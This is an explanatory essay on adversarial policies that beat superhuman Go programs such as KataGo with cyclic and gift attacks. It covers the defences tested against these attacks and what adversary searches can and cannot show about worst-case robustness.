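The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, which on the usual rating scale would put it more than 600 points above KataGo. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on a Go server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. A single rating for each player can't describe these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

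The adversary loses to amateurs because its training rewarded only wins against KataGo. It plays poor moves from the start, falls far behind and depends on its opponent missing a trap. The researchers think even someone with only a few months' experience might find the moves that save the ring. The adversary's search also models every opponent as KataGo. The researchers did not give it an accurate model of human players, though they doubt this would have helped much. The adversary even did badly against an early version of KataGo far weaker than the one it beat.

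The adversary's wins over KataGo must come from a specific weakness in KataGo, because a program that played better Go than KataGo would also beat amateurs, and the adversary loses to them.

### Other programs and human attackers

The same adversary, without further training, won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting these opponents' moves.

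People transferred the attack to other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) dates his defeat of KataGo to 2022. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, and still won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

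### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that occur in the cyclic attack. Networks trained this way soon beat the original adversary almost every time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) then tested whether newly trained adversaries could beat these networks, and tried two defences of their own.

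One defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the defender. For the other defence, the researchers trained a Go program based on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The programs known to be vulnerable almost certainly all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. The researchers judged the transformer program to be about as strong as the best human players when it used 32,768 visits.

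All three kinds of program did well against the original adversary. KataGo's December 2023 network never lost to it, the program from the nine rounds was robust to it, and the transformer program, which had no special training against the attack, lost only 2.5% of games with 512 visits. All three did much worse against adversaries that the researchers had trained or fine-tuned to beat them.

| Program | New adversary | Program's visits | Program's win rate |
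|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 9% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 35% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 73% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 44% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 19% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 96% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 58% |
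| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 22% |

The 73% figure comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. As *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains, KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position, so the adversary keeps a group it had seemed certain to lose. Training this adversary took 6% of the computation used to train the network it beat.

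The cyclic attacks differ in the shape of the ring and of the stones inside it. Humans find these differences slight and every version about equally easy to defend against. The defended programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covers them all. Because the transformer program is also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional networks as the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same weaknesses.

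Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the known cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70% to 24%. A new adversary trained against that network might do better. KataGo has supported transformers since July 2026 and added them to its main training run in August. Its transformer networks are stronger than its earlier ones, but the tests by Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will stop cyclic attacks.

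### Whether KataGo's randomness protected it

KataGo chooses each move by a random draw that favours the moves it has searched most, and it evaluates a random selection of rotated and reflected copies of the board. The adversary could not predict these choices, so they were fresh randomness, but KataGo still lost 97.3% of games with 4,096 visits. The same network guides all its random choices, and it misevaluates the ring whatever the draw. The adversary also sees each move before replying, so it can adapt.

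Mixing strategies, as in Yao's principle, helps when different strategies fail against different opponents. At the settings tested, KataGo beat the cyclic adversary in 2.7% of games and Leela Zero beat it in 93.9%, so an agent that chose between the two programs by coin toss before each game would win about 48%. But an attacker could train a new adversary against the mixture, and Pelrine's version of the attack already beats both programs.

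In principle, a Go program needs no randomness, because both players see the whole board and a perfect deterministic strategy exists. Randomness matters more when players have hidden information, as in Fog of War chess, where they see only the squares that their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game. One sequence of moves beats Obscuro in two turns if Obscuro chooses a particular reply, which it does with small probability. A beginner who knows the sequence can therefore occasionally win with it.

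### What a successful or failed search proves

A program's success probability against any one adversary is an upper limit on its worst-case success probability. With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version of KataGo has a worst-case win rate of at most about 4%, however well it does against professionals. The true worst case may be lower, because a better adversary may exist.

Even a perfect program could not meet a two-thirds threshold against every opponent. The scoring rules used in these tests don't allow draws, so if both sides play perfectly, the same colour always wins. When a coin toss decides the colours, a perfect opponent wins at least half the time, so no program can guarantee a win rate above one-half against every opponent. The 2022 KataGo falls at least 46 percentage points short of one-half. The May 2024 network, which won 44% of games against its new adversary, may be only six points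 short. A slightly stronger ordinary player could produce the same result, so the win rate alone does not show that the network has a flaw. Better evidence is that it lost through blunders that humans easily avoid.

A failed search for an adversary does not set a lower limit on the defender's performance. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat. Someone who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence worked. But the ninth adversary could beat all the earlier defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games against the final defender with 4,096 visits, while the ninth adversary won 42% even when the defender had 16 times as much search.

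Tseng and colleagues therefore use more modest criteria, including how much computing an attacker needs to train a successful adversary and whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would not. A failed search for an adversary is some evidence on the first criterion, if the tester states the method and the budget. It is not a proof like the one for the Miller–Rabin test, which limits the probability of error for every composite number.

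### Rare opponents that anyone can copy

One might object that such opponents are rare in practice. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either weakness before them. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents, and one opponent in a thousand uses the cyclic attack against it at 4,096 visits, its overall win rate falls only to 98.9%. Someone who uses KataGo to study normal games has little reason to worry about the attack.

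But the attack need not stay rare once people know about it. Finding it took over two thousand days of computation on a graphics processor, whereas Pelrine needed only the records of the adversary's games. A participant in the online discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a player ranked 5 kyu, well below expert level, who also reported success with it. If people could win money by beating KataGo, the share of opponents using the attack could rise quickly, and past games would be a poor guide to future ones.

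Developers can also reuse a known attack by training against it. In nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. After the defender has been retrained, the attacker has to search again, but can start from the old adversary. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their adversary against a KataGo network that had learned to resist it, using about half as much computing as the original training. Its win rate against that network with 4,096 visits rose to 47%.
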